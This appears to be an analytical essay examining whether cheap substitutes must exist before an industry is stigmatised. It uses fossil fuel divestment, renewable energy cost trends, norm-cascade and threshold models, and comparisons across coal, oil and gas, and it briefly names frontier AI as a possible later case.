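# Cheap substitutes as a precondition for stigmatising an industry: fossil fuels, tobacco and frontier AI

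## Why would condemning an industry depend on a substitute for what it sells?

An industry is stigmatised when many people disapprove of the whole industry on moral grounds, not just of one firm's conduct, and this disapproval hurts the social standing of people who work for it, invest in it or defend it. Tobacco is the standard example. *The Production of Stigma* (2015), an essay on a Swarthmore College blog, traces how American tobacco companies lost political influence in all but a handful of states, until defending them came to look like gross self-interest. Since about 2011, climate activists have tried to stigmatise coal, oil and gas companies, mainly by urging universities, churches and governments to sell their holdings in them. Some people now want to stigmatise frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the effort to build stronger ones.

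Whether a campaign to stigmatise an industry succeeds or stalls may depend mainly on the market. According to this explanation, people seldom condemn what they cannot do without, so a stigma takes hold only once they can get an affordable and acceptable replacement for what the industry sells. If that is right, activists could not have turned the public against fossil fuels before cheap wind and solar power arrived, and opponents of frontier AI, for which many people see no replacement, are too early. This intuitive explanation conflates several claims that need different evidence.

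### Stigma, norms and substitutes

The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote in 1963 that people stop seeing a stigmatised individual as a whole person and see a "tainted, discounted" one instead. Ferns, Lambert and Günther (2021), in *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism*, apply the idea to whole industries. They draw on management research in which a stigmatised organisation seems to have a deep flaw that discredits it and obscures how it differs from similar organisations. Even a good safety record would not exempt an oil company from the stigma. Stigma in this sense saves people from arguing case by case, as *The Production of Stigma* puts it, and it has force only if something close to a supermajority shares it. For example, few people outside an Amish community care what the Amish think of their use of technology.

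A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor. In their influential article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) write that observers can recognise a breach of a norm because it draws disapproval or stigma. Some norms are vague ("states should protect the climate"), while others forbid a particular activity. In climate politics, the second type is called an anti-fossil fuel norm, such as a norm against opening new coal mines or investing in fossil fuel companies.

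A legitimate substitute meets most of the need the condemned product met, at a bearable price, and is itself socially acceptable. Going without heating is free and respectable, but it does not keep people warm. Very few people can afford a replacement that costs ten times as much. And a campaigner cannot recommend a cheap replacement that people regard as just as bad as the original.

Consumer boycotts illustrate the definition on a small scale. *The Production of Stigma* reports that boycotts of Nestlé, South African wine and Israeli hummus succeeded in tainting their targets, and that most of them concerned products that are "relatively easy to give up", usually one brand or one origin of a common good. A shopper who shunned South African wine could buy Chilean wine instead. Persuading people to give up wine altogether would have been much harder. These boycotts are slightly weaker evidence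 for the substitute theory than they seem, though, because boycotting one brand leaves the industry untouched, and the stigma mostly stayed within particular social groups.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, who have strong views about how others ought to behave, try to persuade an initial group of states to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant was one such entrepreneur, a Genevan banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and founded what became the Red Cross to do it. Norm entrepreneurs nearly always need an organisation like this to work from.

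If enough states adopt a norm early, a cascade follows. States that face no pressure at home now adopt it because others have, as their leaders want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Adoption can speed up sharply. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines had the support of 60 states in May 1997 and 124 by that December. Finnemore and Sikkink infer from cases like these that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have signed up. It also matters which states sign. France and Britain made landmines, so their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country with none to give up.

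The same article lists conditions that make a norm more likely to succeed. Governments that feel insecure about their standing adopt norms more eagerly. Norms spread better when admired states hold them, when they are clear, when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, when they resemble existing norms, and when a war or a depression has discredited older ideas. The list does not include a substitute for what the norm forbids. This is only weak evidence against the substitute theory, because the article draws mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war, which usually involve no customers to supply.

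Finnemore and Sikkink compare the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage with the temperance campaign, which many of the same people joined but which never reached its tipping point. They attribute this to the kind of harm at issue. The lack of a substitute for alcohol could also explain it. But they add that norms against drinking and smoking suddenly grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke. That knowledge changed the moral case without giving drinkers and smokers a new product to turn to.

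### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that stigma cannot take hold without a substitute. A weaker version is that a substitute makes stigma more likely or quicker to develop, but a campaign can stigmatise an industry without one. The narrowest version is that a substitute is needed only to turn existing stigma into law. On this view, people may come to despise an industry that has no replacement, but legislators will not ban or shrink it until voters have an alternative.

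Research on international bans gives some reason to distinguish what creates a stigma from what makes a ban effective. In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) studied how states came to outlaw piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and the killing of endangered animals. He found that religious belief, humanitarian feeling, fear and prejudice, none of them tied to economic or political advantage, helped to create these prohibitions. Whether a prohibition then suppressed the activity also depended on how vulnerable the activity was to enforcement. In his sequence, an activity starts out legitimate, moral campaigners redefine it as an evil and agitate for criminal laws, states pass those laws, and in some cases the activity then declines until it survives only in obscure places. Technology can influence that last step. A substitute might well matter there, by reducing demand long after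 the activity has been condemned.

*The Production of Stigma* reports that in almost every case the author could think of, good or bad, some part of the state acted before stigma took hold among the public. It concludes that a target must already be politically vulnerable, and it suggested in 2015 that fossil fuel companies might be nearing that point, partly because alternative energy was becoming economically viable. If that order is right, a substitute that makes the first laws possible would also help produce the popular stigma that follows them, and the narrow version of the claim would widen to include stigma. The evidence is a set of brief historical sketches, which raise this possibility but don't settle it.

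Four kinds of evidence can tell the versions apart.

| Evidence | If a substitute is a precondition | If it only helps | If it only turns stigma into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The substitute comes before the stigma every time | Stigma may come first and grow faster once the substitute arrives | Stigma may come first, but strict laws wait for the substitute |
| Different products of one industry | Only replaceable products carry a stigma | Replaceable products carry a stronger one | Similar stigma, stricter laws on replaceable products |
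| Different countries | No stigma where the substitute is missing or dear | Weaker stigma there | Similar stigma, weaker laws there |
| Counterexamples | One clear case of stigma without a substitute refutes the claim | Single cases prove little either way | A strict ban without a substitute counts against the claim |

All of this depends on measuring stigma separately from sales. If coal consumption falls after gas becomes cheap, buyers may simply be saving money, and counting the fall as moral disapproval would make substitutes appear to cause stigma every time. Finnemore and Sikkink offer a better measure. They separate the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour, and look for justifications as evidence of the norm. When the United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in Korea, it showed that a norm against them existed, because it would not have needed to justify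 a practice that nobody condemned. Similarly, we can date the stigma on an industry from when its defenders begin to make excuses for it.

Even accurate dates for when a substitute arrived and when condemnation began may not settle whether one caused the other. Disapproval can help create a substitute by attracting subsidies, research money and customers willing to pay extra, so a replacement that arrives in the middle of a campaign may be partly a result of it. People may also condemn an industry because they expect a replacement soon. Comparisons between products or countries are difficult because other things differ too. A dirtier fuel may be both easier to replace and easier to hate, and a rich country can more easily afford both to buy the substitute and to act on its moral objections.

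The sharpest test of the precondition claim is to look for counterexamples, meaning stigmas that arose without a substitute. This test is also the easiest to spoil, because people can always do without a product. If abstinence counts as a substitute, no counterexample is possible and the claim is trivially true. This is why a substitute must meet most of the need, as stated above.

### What a substitute changes

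The most obvious effect of a better substitute is to lower the exit cost, which is what a person, company or state loses by switching from the condemned product to its best substitute. If a commuter values driving to work at £4,000 a year and a bus pass would give her £3,000 of that value, her exit cost is £1,000. As better buses lower that cost, moral doubts about driving that were once too weak to change her behaviour eventually become enough to make her switch.

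Campaigners are also more credible when people can more easily stop using the product they condemn. Ferns and colleagues found that activists in the fossil fuel divestment movement set a moral ingroup against an immoral industry, borrowing much of the material from earlier campaigns against apartheid and tobacco. This took effort, because modern societies use the industry's products every day and could as easily celebrate it for the economic development it made possible. An activist who flies to a rally against oil companies is easily accused of hypocrisy. *The Production of Stigma* treats this as a serious weakness, because people who moralise have to be seen living up to their own standard, and campaigners who dismiss questions about their own consumption lose the authority that stigma needs. People who can heat their homes and get to work without fossil fuels can meet that standard much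 more easily.

The exit-cost argument overlooks, however, that the people who stigmatise an industry are often not giving up its product. A university that sells its oil shares can buy other shares, and a graduate who turns down a tobacco company can usually find another employer. Neither needs a replacement for petrol or cigarettes. Ferns and colleagues report that by 2020 more than 1,000 institutions, with combined assets of over $14 trillion, had committed to divest from fossil fuels. The price of solar panels had little direct effect on what that decision cost them. Blaming producers is also attractive because it excuses consumers. Exit cost should therefore matter most for bans and taxes, which require consumers to change, and less for the social standing of the people who run the industry. This favours the narrow version of the claim.

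A substitute also takes away the defence that there is no choice. People generally excuse someone who does harm because every alternative is worse, and a company that supplies a necessity can share in that excuse. Once an alternative is on sale, continuing to sell the harmful product looks like a choice. But the defence may achieve little even while it is available. The American government pleaded special circumstances in Korea and in the end refused to support the landmine treaty, yet the norm against landmines spread to more than a hundred other states. An industry that pleads necessity also already faces some disapproval, so removing that defence can strengthen a stigma but can hardly start one.

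The third effect of a substitute is to create businesses that gain from the condemnation. A firm that makes heat pumps benefits when people come to think badly of gas boilers. It can pay for lobbying and advertising, and its employees vote. Before such firms exist, the people who would profit from the norm are scattered or absent, while those who would lose from it are organised and rich. These businesses help a campaign, though the record of norm entrepreneurs suggests that campaigns seldom begin with them. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain most norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or belief in a cause, and Nadelmann likewise found moral motives unconnected with profit. Commercial allies also want a norm that condemns their competitors' products but not their own.

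The remaining mechanism is psychological, in that a substitute may make it easier to admit that there is a problem. Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem exists when its proposed solution is unwelcome. The main evidence for it comes from two Duke University researchers, Campbell and Kay, whose *Solution Aversion* (2014) reports four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. The experiments had 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*.

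In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. One version of the policy relied on a carbon tax or other government regulation, and another on the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. Among Republicans who read about the market solution, 55% said they believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted. Among those who read about regulation, 22% did. The choice of solution made no difference to Democrats. (Figures of 64% and 17% also circulate, for instance in Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014). They come from the same research but measure agreement with the findings of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science.)

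Conservatives are not the only people who show this bias. The crime study paired the problem of violent home break-ins with a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. Participants who favoured gun control tended to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposal was to loosen the laws.

This result offers some support for the substitute theory but falls well short of proof. Campbell and Kay varied the type of solution but not its price. Republicans who warmed to green technology may have liked the absence of government, and might have reacted the same way to an expensive technology or coldly to a cheap one introduced through regulation. The result is therefore more relevant to a substitute's acceptability than to its affordability. The study was also small, with 188 people divided between two parties and two policies, an average of 47 per group. Duke University reports that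 the researchers themselves think larger samples would give a clearer picture. Finally, people can agree that the world will warm without despising oil companies.

Still, the finding fits what stigma requires. A campaign to stigmatise an industry needs something like a supermajority, so it has to persuade reluctant people, and they were the ones whose beliefs changed.

### Five states and a threshold

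A simple model shows how a modest change in exit cost can have a large effect, and why a substitute still isn't necessary. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced this kind of model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Everyone has two options, and the advantages and drawbacks of each depend on how many others have chosen it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before it is worthwhile for that person to act.

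Take five states that are considering a ban on some product. Their exit costs are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each state feels a moral conviction worth 1, and each state that has already joined adds social pressure worth 2. If *k* states have joined, another state joins when

1 + 2*k* ≥ its exit cost.

At the start, *k* is 0 and the left side is 1. The most willing state has an exit cost of 2, so it stays out, and since no state has joined, there is no pressure on the others. The ban fails, even though the left side was only 1 short of the most willing state's exit cost.

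If a substitute cuts every exit cost by 1, the costs become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The most willing state joins, because the left side of the condition is 1 and now equals its exit cost. That raises the left side to 3, which brings in the next state, and so on until all five have joined. If campaigners instead raise moral conviction from 1 to 2 and the exit costs stay at their original levels, the condition becomes 2 + 2*k* ≥ exit cost, and all five states again join in turn.

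| States already in | Conviction plus pressure, at conviction 1 | Next state's cost, no substitute | Next state's cost, with substitute | Conviction plus pressure, at conviction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The two routes have the same effect because the condition depends only on the difference between cost and conviction. In this model, a substitute can therefore lead to a cascade but isn't necessary for one.

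Small changes in the starting numbers can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the third state's exit cost had been 7 instead of 6. The substitute would cut it to 6, and the first two states would join as before. Conviction plus pressure would then be 5, too little to move the third state, so the cascade would stop with three states outside. Yet the average exit cost is almost the same in the two cases (6 and 6.2). *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* stresses that groups with similar average preferences can end up in very different places, and warns that it is hazardous to infer what individuals wanted from what the group did. Someone who sees a ban spread just after a substitute arrives cannot tell from that alone whether exit costs fell or convictions rose.

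A substitute also does not have to help every state. With the original costs, a substitute that lowers only the most willing state's exit cost, from 2 to 1, leads that state to join. The next state does not join, because its cost is 4 and the total is only 3. But if each member's example is worth 3 instead of 2, the total reaches 4 after the first state joins, so the second state joins and the other three follow. Social pressure alone could not have done this, however strong, because it is worth nothing until a state has joined.

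The model treats conviction and cost as separate, but the Duke experiments suggest that they may not be. If people believe in a problem more readily when it has an acceptable solution, a substitute both lowers the cost and raises conviction. The model's numbers are also conveniently close together. If the lowest exit cost had been 12, conviction would have had to rise twelvefold before any state moved. Knowing that a substitute is not strictly necessary would then be little help to a campaigner who had none to offer.

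## Which came first, cheap renewable energy or the stigma on fossil fuels?

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began the campaign to stigmatise fossil fuel companies in 2011, when they urged the college to sell its coal shares. That year, a new American wind farm had just become cheaper than a new gas-fired power station. A new solar farm still cost almost twice as much as gas, and batteries were too expensive to store much wind or solar power. So the campaigners had part of a substitute when they started and a much better one ten years later. This order of events counts against the claim that an industry can be stigmatised only once a cheap substitute exists. It leaves open whether cheap renewables later helped the stigma to spread, and whether the campaigners helped to make renewables cheap.

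### Two timelines

Analysts usually compare power sources by levelised cost, the average price per megawatt-hour that a new plant would have to earn over its life to cover construction, fuel, upkeep and a return to investors. (An American home uses roughly a megawatt-hour a month.) The table below shows unsubsidised costs from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an annual survey of American power plants by the investment bank Lazard.

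*What Drives Norm Success* (Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf, 2019) describes the early history of divestment. The campaign had reached about fifty campuses by the spring of 2012. That year the environmentalist Bill McKibben brought it to a wide public with an article in *Rolling Stone*, and 350.org, an organisation he had founded, went on to coordinate campaigns around the world. Totals for the assets owned by institutions that have promised to divest come from Shankleman's *Global divestment push delivers pledges totalling $2.6tr* for 2015, Murray's *Fossil fuel divestment pledges top $5tr* for 2016, and Blondeel's *Taking away a "social licence"* (2019) for 2018. Later totals come from Stand.earth, the environmental group that keeps the database of pledges, in *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021) and *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Surpasses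 1600+ Commitments* (2023), and from CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025).

| Year | New solar ($/MWh) | New onshore wind ($/MWh) | New gas ($/MWh) | Divestment campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 359 | 135 | 83 | – |
| 2011 | 157 | 71 | 83 | First campus campaign, at Swarthmore |
| 2012 | 125 | 72 | 75 | About 50 campuses; McKibben's article |
| 2014 | 79 | 59 | 74 | Rockefeller Brothers Fund promises to divest; Stanford drops coal |
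| 2015 | 64 | 55 | 65 | Pledges from owners of $2.6 trillion |
| 2016 | 55 | 47 | 63 | Nearly $5.2 trillion |
| 2018 | 43 | 42 | 58 | 1,000th institution; almost $8 trillion |
| 2021 | 36 | 38 | 60 | 1,485 institutions; $39.2 trillion |
| 2023 | 60 | 50 | 70 | Over 1,600 institutions; $40.6 trillion |
| 2025 | 58 | 61 | 78 | 1,667 institutions; $40.76 trillion |
| 2026 | 69 | 68 | 90 | – |

The trillions make the campaign look bigger than it is because they include everything an institution manages. A pension fund with $100 billion that sells $1 billion of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total. Blondeel cites an estimate that the assets actually committed to divestment came to about $36 billion, less than 1% of the $4.9 trillion of privately owned fossil fuel assets worldwide. Banks provided $906 billion of finance for fossil fuels in 2025, according to RRI's *Banking on Climate Chaos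 2026* (2026). Still, an institution that pledges to divest says publicly that it thinks owning these shares is wrong, or at least unwise, so the number of pledges is a rough guide to the industry's standing.

The number of institutions committed to divesting from fossil fuels did not simply follow the price of renewables. Between October 2019 and October 2021 it rose by a third, from 1,118 to 1,485, while their combined assets more than tripled, which suggests that the institutions that joined later were much larger. Over the next four years, the number rose by only 12% and the assets by 4%. This slowdown is hard to explain if cheap renewables were driving the stigma, because solar power with batteries was starting to undercut new coal and gas plants in sunny places. The most willing institutions may already have signed up, and the political retreat from climate policy probably put others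 off. In the United States, renewables also lost part of their price advantage. New solar cost 40% less than new gas in 2021, but only 23% less in 2026.

### What could renewables replace, and when?

In 2009 renewables could replace almost nothing on cost alone. By 2011 wind could undercut new gas plants, and by 2015 solar could too, though only by a dollar. Wind and solar farms were then a cheap alternative to new power stations when the wind blew or the sun shone.

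Wind and solar power couldn't cheaply supply a city on a still evening. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates that the cost of a large grid battery fell by about 95% between 2010 and 2025, to $140 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. That implies a cost of roughly $2,800 in 2010. It was still $192 in 2024, according to IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025). Wind turbines also couldn't replace the petrol in a car or the gas in a boiler until the owner bought an electric car or a heat pump.

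Cheaper batteries then widened the range of uses for renewable energy. At sunny sites, the cost of solar power with enough storage to run almost around the clock fell from over $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to between $54 and $82 in 2025. New coal power in China costs $70 to $85 and new gas power worldwide more than $100, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). In *The Renewable Energy Train Has Left the Station* (2026), McKibben writes that sun, wind and batteries became cheaper than burning fuel about five years ago, some nine years after his *Rolling Stone* article. He now recommends electric cars, heat pumps and induction cookers as "substitution, not sacrifice", which he could hardly have said to most households in 2012.

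Dardour and colleagues put the global average cost of power from new plants in 2025 at $44 per megawatt-hour for solar, 89% less than in 2010, and $33 for onshore wind, 71% less. Without China, the averages would be $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened worldwide that year produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could have.

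Cheap new renewable plants do not always undercut existing fossil fuel plants, though. Lazard estimates that a paid-off American gas plant can run for $32 to $51 per megawatt-hour, and a coal plant for $34 to $69, while new solar costs $69 on average. The US Energy Information Administration warns, in *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), that direct comparisons of levelised cost are a misleading test of competitiveness. A megawatt-hour at noon in June, after all, is worth less than one on a January evening. Storage has also become more expensive in the United States, where tariffs have cut off much of the supply of cheap Chinese battery cells. Even in 2026, then, whether fossil fuels have a cheap substitute depends on the use and the place.

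### The first excuses

Universities and oil companies began making the kind of excuses that reveal a stigma early in the divestment campaign. Harvard's leaders said in 2013 that its endowment was an economic resource, not a tool for social or political change. Brown's president said the same year that the industry's social harm did not outweigh its social and economic benefits. In 2014 Shell and Exxon published reports, at their investors' request, denying that their assets would lose value. Blondeel and colleagues take such statements as evidence of a norm.

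When Harvard and Brown explained why they would not divest from fossil fuels, new solar power cost a third more than new gas power, and wind was only slightly cheaper than gas. Brown came close to arguing that fossil fuels were necessary, which was reasonable at the time, but students kept calling for divestment.

The campaigners' own reasons for starting had little to do with prices either. Blondeel attributes the timing to a growing sense of urgency about the climate, political deadlock after the Copenhagen climate summit and an American emissions trading bill both failed, and disappointment with campaigns to change people's lifestyles. McKibben argued that people rightly thought their individual choices would make no decisive difference to the climate, and that activists should blame the industry instead. He turned to stigma partly because consumers were not switching, which is nearly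 the reverse of what the substitute theory would predict.

An earlier failure fits the theory better. In the 1990s Greenpeace tried and failed to convince insurance companies that climate change threatened their profits and that they should move their investments from fossil fuels to renewable energy. Blondeel suggests that politics, climate science and public awareness were not yet ready, and he may be right. But Greenpeace was also asking the insurers to invest in an industry that was then tiny and expensive.

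### How cheap renewables changed the argument

Falling prices may have made the campaign easier to win, even if they did not start it. Fergus Green argues this in detail in *Structural conditions affecting the spread of AFFNs*, an online supplement to his 2018 article on anti-fossil fuel norms (AFFNs). He divides the history at about 2014.

In the earlier period, solar and wind power were marginal outside a few countries such as Germany and Denmark. Cutting emissions therefore looked expensive, and governments treated it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the cuts to others, although all would gain if everyone made them. Diplomats responded with binding targets, elaborate emissions accounts and carbon trading. Their principle was to cut emissions wherever it was cheapest, without favouring or condemning any technology, so a moral norm against coal or oil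 would not have fitted their approach. China, which was rapidly building steelworks and cities, expected to need more fossil fuel for decades.

By the mid-2010s renewable power was competitive in many countries. A world without fossil fuels needs other energy sources that people can afford and accept. Green argues that the spread of renewables made a phase-down politically viable, especially for coal. Their spread also made the campaigners' message more plausible, as solar panels were becoming a common sight. Companies and households that had bought renewable equipment wanted to protect their investment and often supported further climate policy. Politicians began to present cutting emissions as a way to grow the economy, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement of 2015.

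This argument comes closest to making cheap renewables a precondition when it concerns an actual phase-down of fossil fuels, which almost by definition requires replacement energy. Green is more cautious about norms. He concludes that conditions had become much more favourable to them, but that their spread would still depend considerably on campaigners' skill. He also describes changes unrelated to cheap solar power. The failure of the Copenhagen summit in 2009, when solar power cost over four times as much as gas, led some activists to turn to moral norms. China's long surge in coal use paused after 2013, as its economy slowed and smog angered the public. The supplement describes how these developments reinforced one another, but provides no way to measure how much each contributed.

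### Why large investors came later

Blondeel and colleagues traced two campaigns to see why each gained support when it did. They hypothesise that people adopt a norm more readily when it also solves another problem they already have.

The moral argument came first in the divestment campaign. McKibben's slogan was that if it is wrong to damage the climate, it is also "wrong to profit from this wreckage". Between 2011 and 2014 this persuaded some churches, foundations and colleges, but few others. Professional asset managers replied that the law obliged them to seek the best return for their clients. Campaigners also had a financial argument. In November 2011 Carbon Tracker, a London think tank, had warned of "stranded assets", meaning oil fields, mines and power plants that lose their value before the end of their working lives. But investors took little notice until Mark Carney, then governor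 of the Bank of England, repeated the warning in a 2015 speech.

Several large institutions then decided to sell fossil fuel shares. The case for divesting New York City's pension funds, worth $193 billion, combined the two arguments. After Hurricane Sandy flooded the city in 2012, local campaigners pressed the funds to sell their coal shares first, because the funds owned fewer of them and coal's economic prospects were poor. The mayor supported this in 2015, and in 2018 he announced that the funds would sell their shares in companies that own fossil fuel reserves, for both climate and financial reasons. In 2019 Norway decided that its sovereign wealth fund would drop companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas. The government said it wanted to make the country less dependent on the oil price, a reason that required no moral argument.

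Cheap renewables contributed only indirectly to the stigma on fossil fuels. Blondeel notes that new climate laws, environmental damage or competition from renewables can strand assets, and only the last requires a cheap substitute. Carbon Tracker's first reports relied mainly on the global warming limit that governments were discussing. If governments kept to that limit, companies could not burn all their reserves, whatever solar panels cost. As renewables became cheaper, investors had a second reason to worry, which did not depend on governments keeping to the limit.

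The other campaign, against government subsidies for fossil fuels, went in the opposite direction. In the 1980s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund wanted to cut these subsidies to save public money, but had limited success. Environmental groups took up the cause in the late 1990s. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, who needed to cut their budgets after the financial crisis, promised to phase the subsidies out. More than forty countries later began reforms, and the International Energy Agency estimated that subsidies to consumers in 2014 would have been 24% higher without reforms made since 2009.

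Attempts to cut fuel subsidies have led to unrest in at least nineteen countries since 2006. Divestment costs consumers nothing directly, whereas a subsidy cut raises the price of petrol for people who may have no other way to get to work. This gives some support to the narrow version of the substitute claim, that a substitute matters more for laws than for stigma. However, Blondeel and colleagues attribute the resistance to interest groups, distrust of the institutions in charge and governments' implicit promise of cheap fuel.

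The two campaigns look more like evidence that cheap substitutes help to stigmatise an industry than that they are necessary. The moral argument persuaded a small group before 2015, which should not have happened if stigma required a financially attractive alternative. The financial argument then enlarged that group. Even in 2019, religious bodies, foundations, governments, charities and educational institutions accounted for almost 85% of the pledges. Someone who believes a cheap substitute is necessary could reply that a few colleges and churches don't amount to a stigma, and that serious condemnation began in 2015, the year solar power became cheaper than gas. The dates alone cannot refute this, because Carney's speech, the *Guardian*'s divestment campaign and the Paris Agreement all came in that same year.

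The study can't settle the question either. Blondeel and colleagues call it a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a full test. They chose two campaigns that seemed to suit their theory and did not compare them with campaigns that never made a financial argument. They also could not tell whether the financial argument changed the minds of people who already cared about the climate or brought in people who cared only about money. They studied financial prudence, not the price of renewables. There is little evidence that investors who avoid fossil fuels earn higher returns, so a prediction about the future persuaded the large funds.

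### Who made renewables cheap?

People who worried about the climate helped to bring down the price of renewables. Green writes that growing awareness of climate change in the 1990s and 2000s led governments, notably in Germany and Denmark, to support solar and wind power when neither could compete. Chinese factories then produced the equipment on a huge scale.

The learning curve shows why early support matters so much. For many manufactured goods, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage every time total output to date doubles. This percentage is the learning rate. After *n* doublings,

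cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ.

With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost. Ten doublings leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the starting cost.

| Doublings | Total output, as a multiple of the start | Cost left, at a 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 51% |
| 5 | 32 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11% |

The first five doublings remove two-thirds of the cost but require only about 3% of the output needed for all ten. A government that subsidises solar panels early therefore pays a high price for each panel but has to buy relatively few. Everyone who buys later benefits, which is how a handful of countries could change the price of electricity worldwide.

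Real learning rates have been even higher. Dardour and colleagues estimate about 34% for the installed cost of solar power and 25% for onshore wind. Global onshore wind capacity grew 6.7-fold between 2010 and 2025, or about 2.7 doublings. At 25% per doubling, the cost should have fallen by about 55%, and it fell by 59%. Some agreement is expected, because the researchers estimated the learning rate from past costs.

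The curve also does not prove that higher output lowers costs, because lower prices lead people to buy more, which in turn increases output. Dardour and colleagues built this feedback into their model. Factors other than output affect costs and prices too. The price of solar panels fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that they were selling at close to the cost of production. In the United States, the levelised cost of solar power almost doubled between 2021 and 2026, even though the world was producing more panels than ever. Lazard attributes the recent increases to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply problems.

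Climate concern was one of the main motives for the policies that made renewable energy cheap, at least in the countries that adopted them first. China also wanted new export industries and cleaner air. The same concern about the climate motivated the students who campaigned for divestment. Part of the apparent link between cheap renewables and stigma may therefore come from this shared cause, rather than from either one affecting the other.

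### Did the stigma itself lower costs?

A government can subsidise wind farms to protect the climate without condemning coal companies, and when support for renewables began, diplomats largely avoided singling out fossil fuels. The stigma came too late to explain most of the early progress in renewable energy. By 2012, when the divestment campaign consisted of about fifty campus groups and a magazine article, the cost of American solar power had already fallen by 65% in three years. It halved again by 2015, before the large investors had joined the campaign.

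After that, stigma could have helped by lowering the cost of capital for clean projects. Solar and wind farms burn no fuel, so nearly all their costs come at the beginning, and the cost of their power depends heavily on the return investors demand. Lazard estimates that new solar power costs $69 per megawatt-hour when the cost of capital is 7.7%, and $62 when it is 6.5%. Investors who shunned oil companies might have accepted the lower return if they had been eager enough to own solar farms.

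Nobody has shown that the stigma on fossil fuels made renewable energy cheaper on any scale. Blondeel and colleagues found no systematic evidence that divestment had even raised the cost of capital for fossil fuel companies, which is the effect one would expect first. The German broadcaster DW quotes an observer who said that when some banks lent less to the industry, total lending stayed the same because "someone else stepped in". Support policies had a much clearer effect. Dardour and colleagues cite research finding that well-designed long-term contracts, which guarantee a project's income, cut the levelised cost of power by 30–40% through cheaper finance alone.

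Stigma may have done more through politics. A government whose voters despise oil companies has more reason to subsidise their competitors and less reason to fear their lobbyists. The effect would be hard to measure, because the same voters would probably have supported renewables anyway. It could also explain only the later part of the fall in costs, after German and Danish subsidies and Chinese factories had made solar and wind power substantial industries.

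## Why is coal easier to condemn than oil and gas?

At the UN climate summit in Glasgow in 2021, governments called for a "phasedown" of coal power. They did not call for a move away from oil and gas until 2023. The same activists campaign against all three fuels, and burning any of them warms the planet, so comparing the fuels tests the substitute theory better than dates alone. If substitutes matter, the fuel with the best and cheapest replacement should have drawn the strongest condemnation.

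### Four uses of fossil fuels

| Use | Main replacements | How good they are | How far condemnation has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal in power stations | Wind, solar and batteries; nuclear; hydropower; gas | Often cheaper than a new coal plant, not always cheaper than an old one | National promises to close all plants; named in UN summit texts since 2021 |
| Oil in cars | Electric cars | Good for most drivers, but they need chargers and often tax breaks | Some end dates for sales of new petrol cars; few limits on producing oil |
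| Gas in heating and industry | Heat pumps, district heating, electric furnaces | Good for homes, at a high initial cost; patchy in industry | Many governments still defend gas as a cleaner "bridge" fuel |
| Aviation fuel | Sustainable fuels; trains for short trips | Scarce and expensive, except where there is a fast train | Almost no bans |

Fuels with better substitutes tend to draw more condemnation, from coal at the high end to aviation fuel at the low end. *The equity dimensions of anti-fossil fuel norms* (Nazareth, Shawoo and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why the norm against coal spread first: renewables are cheap, coal emits the most carbon, and closing coal plants cleans the local air. The paper draws partly on 14 expert interviews, which the researchers did not analyse systematically, so these reasons are informed opinion rather than measured effects.

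Cars fit the pattern less well. Norway exempted electric cars from a purchase tax of up to $20,000 and later built public chargers, according to *Renewables Have Won* (2020), a chapter from Canadian economist Mark Jaccard's book on climate policy. Electric and plug-in cars reached half of Norwegian sales by 2018. Yet Norway still produces oil. Electric cars replace the petrol that drivers use but not the revenue that the state earns from oil. Nigeria's minister told a conference in April 2026 that oil makes up about 80% of his country's exports. Countries like these could have excellent substitutes for every use of oil and still face a very high cost if they stopped producing it.

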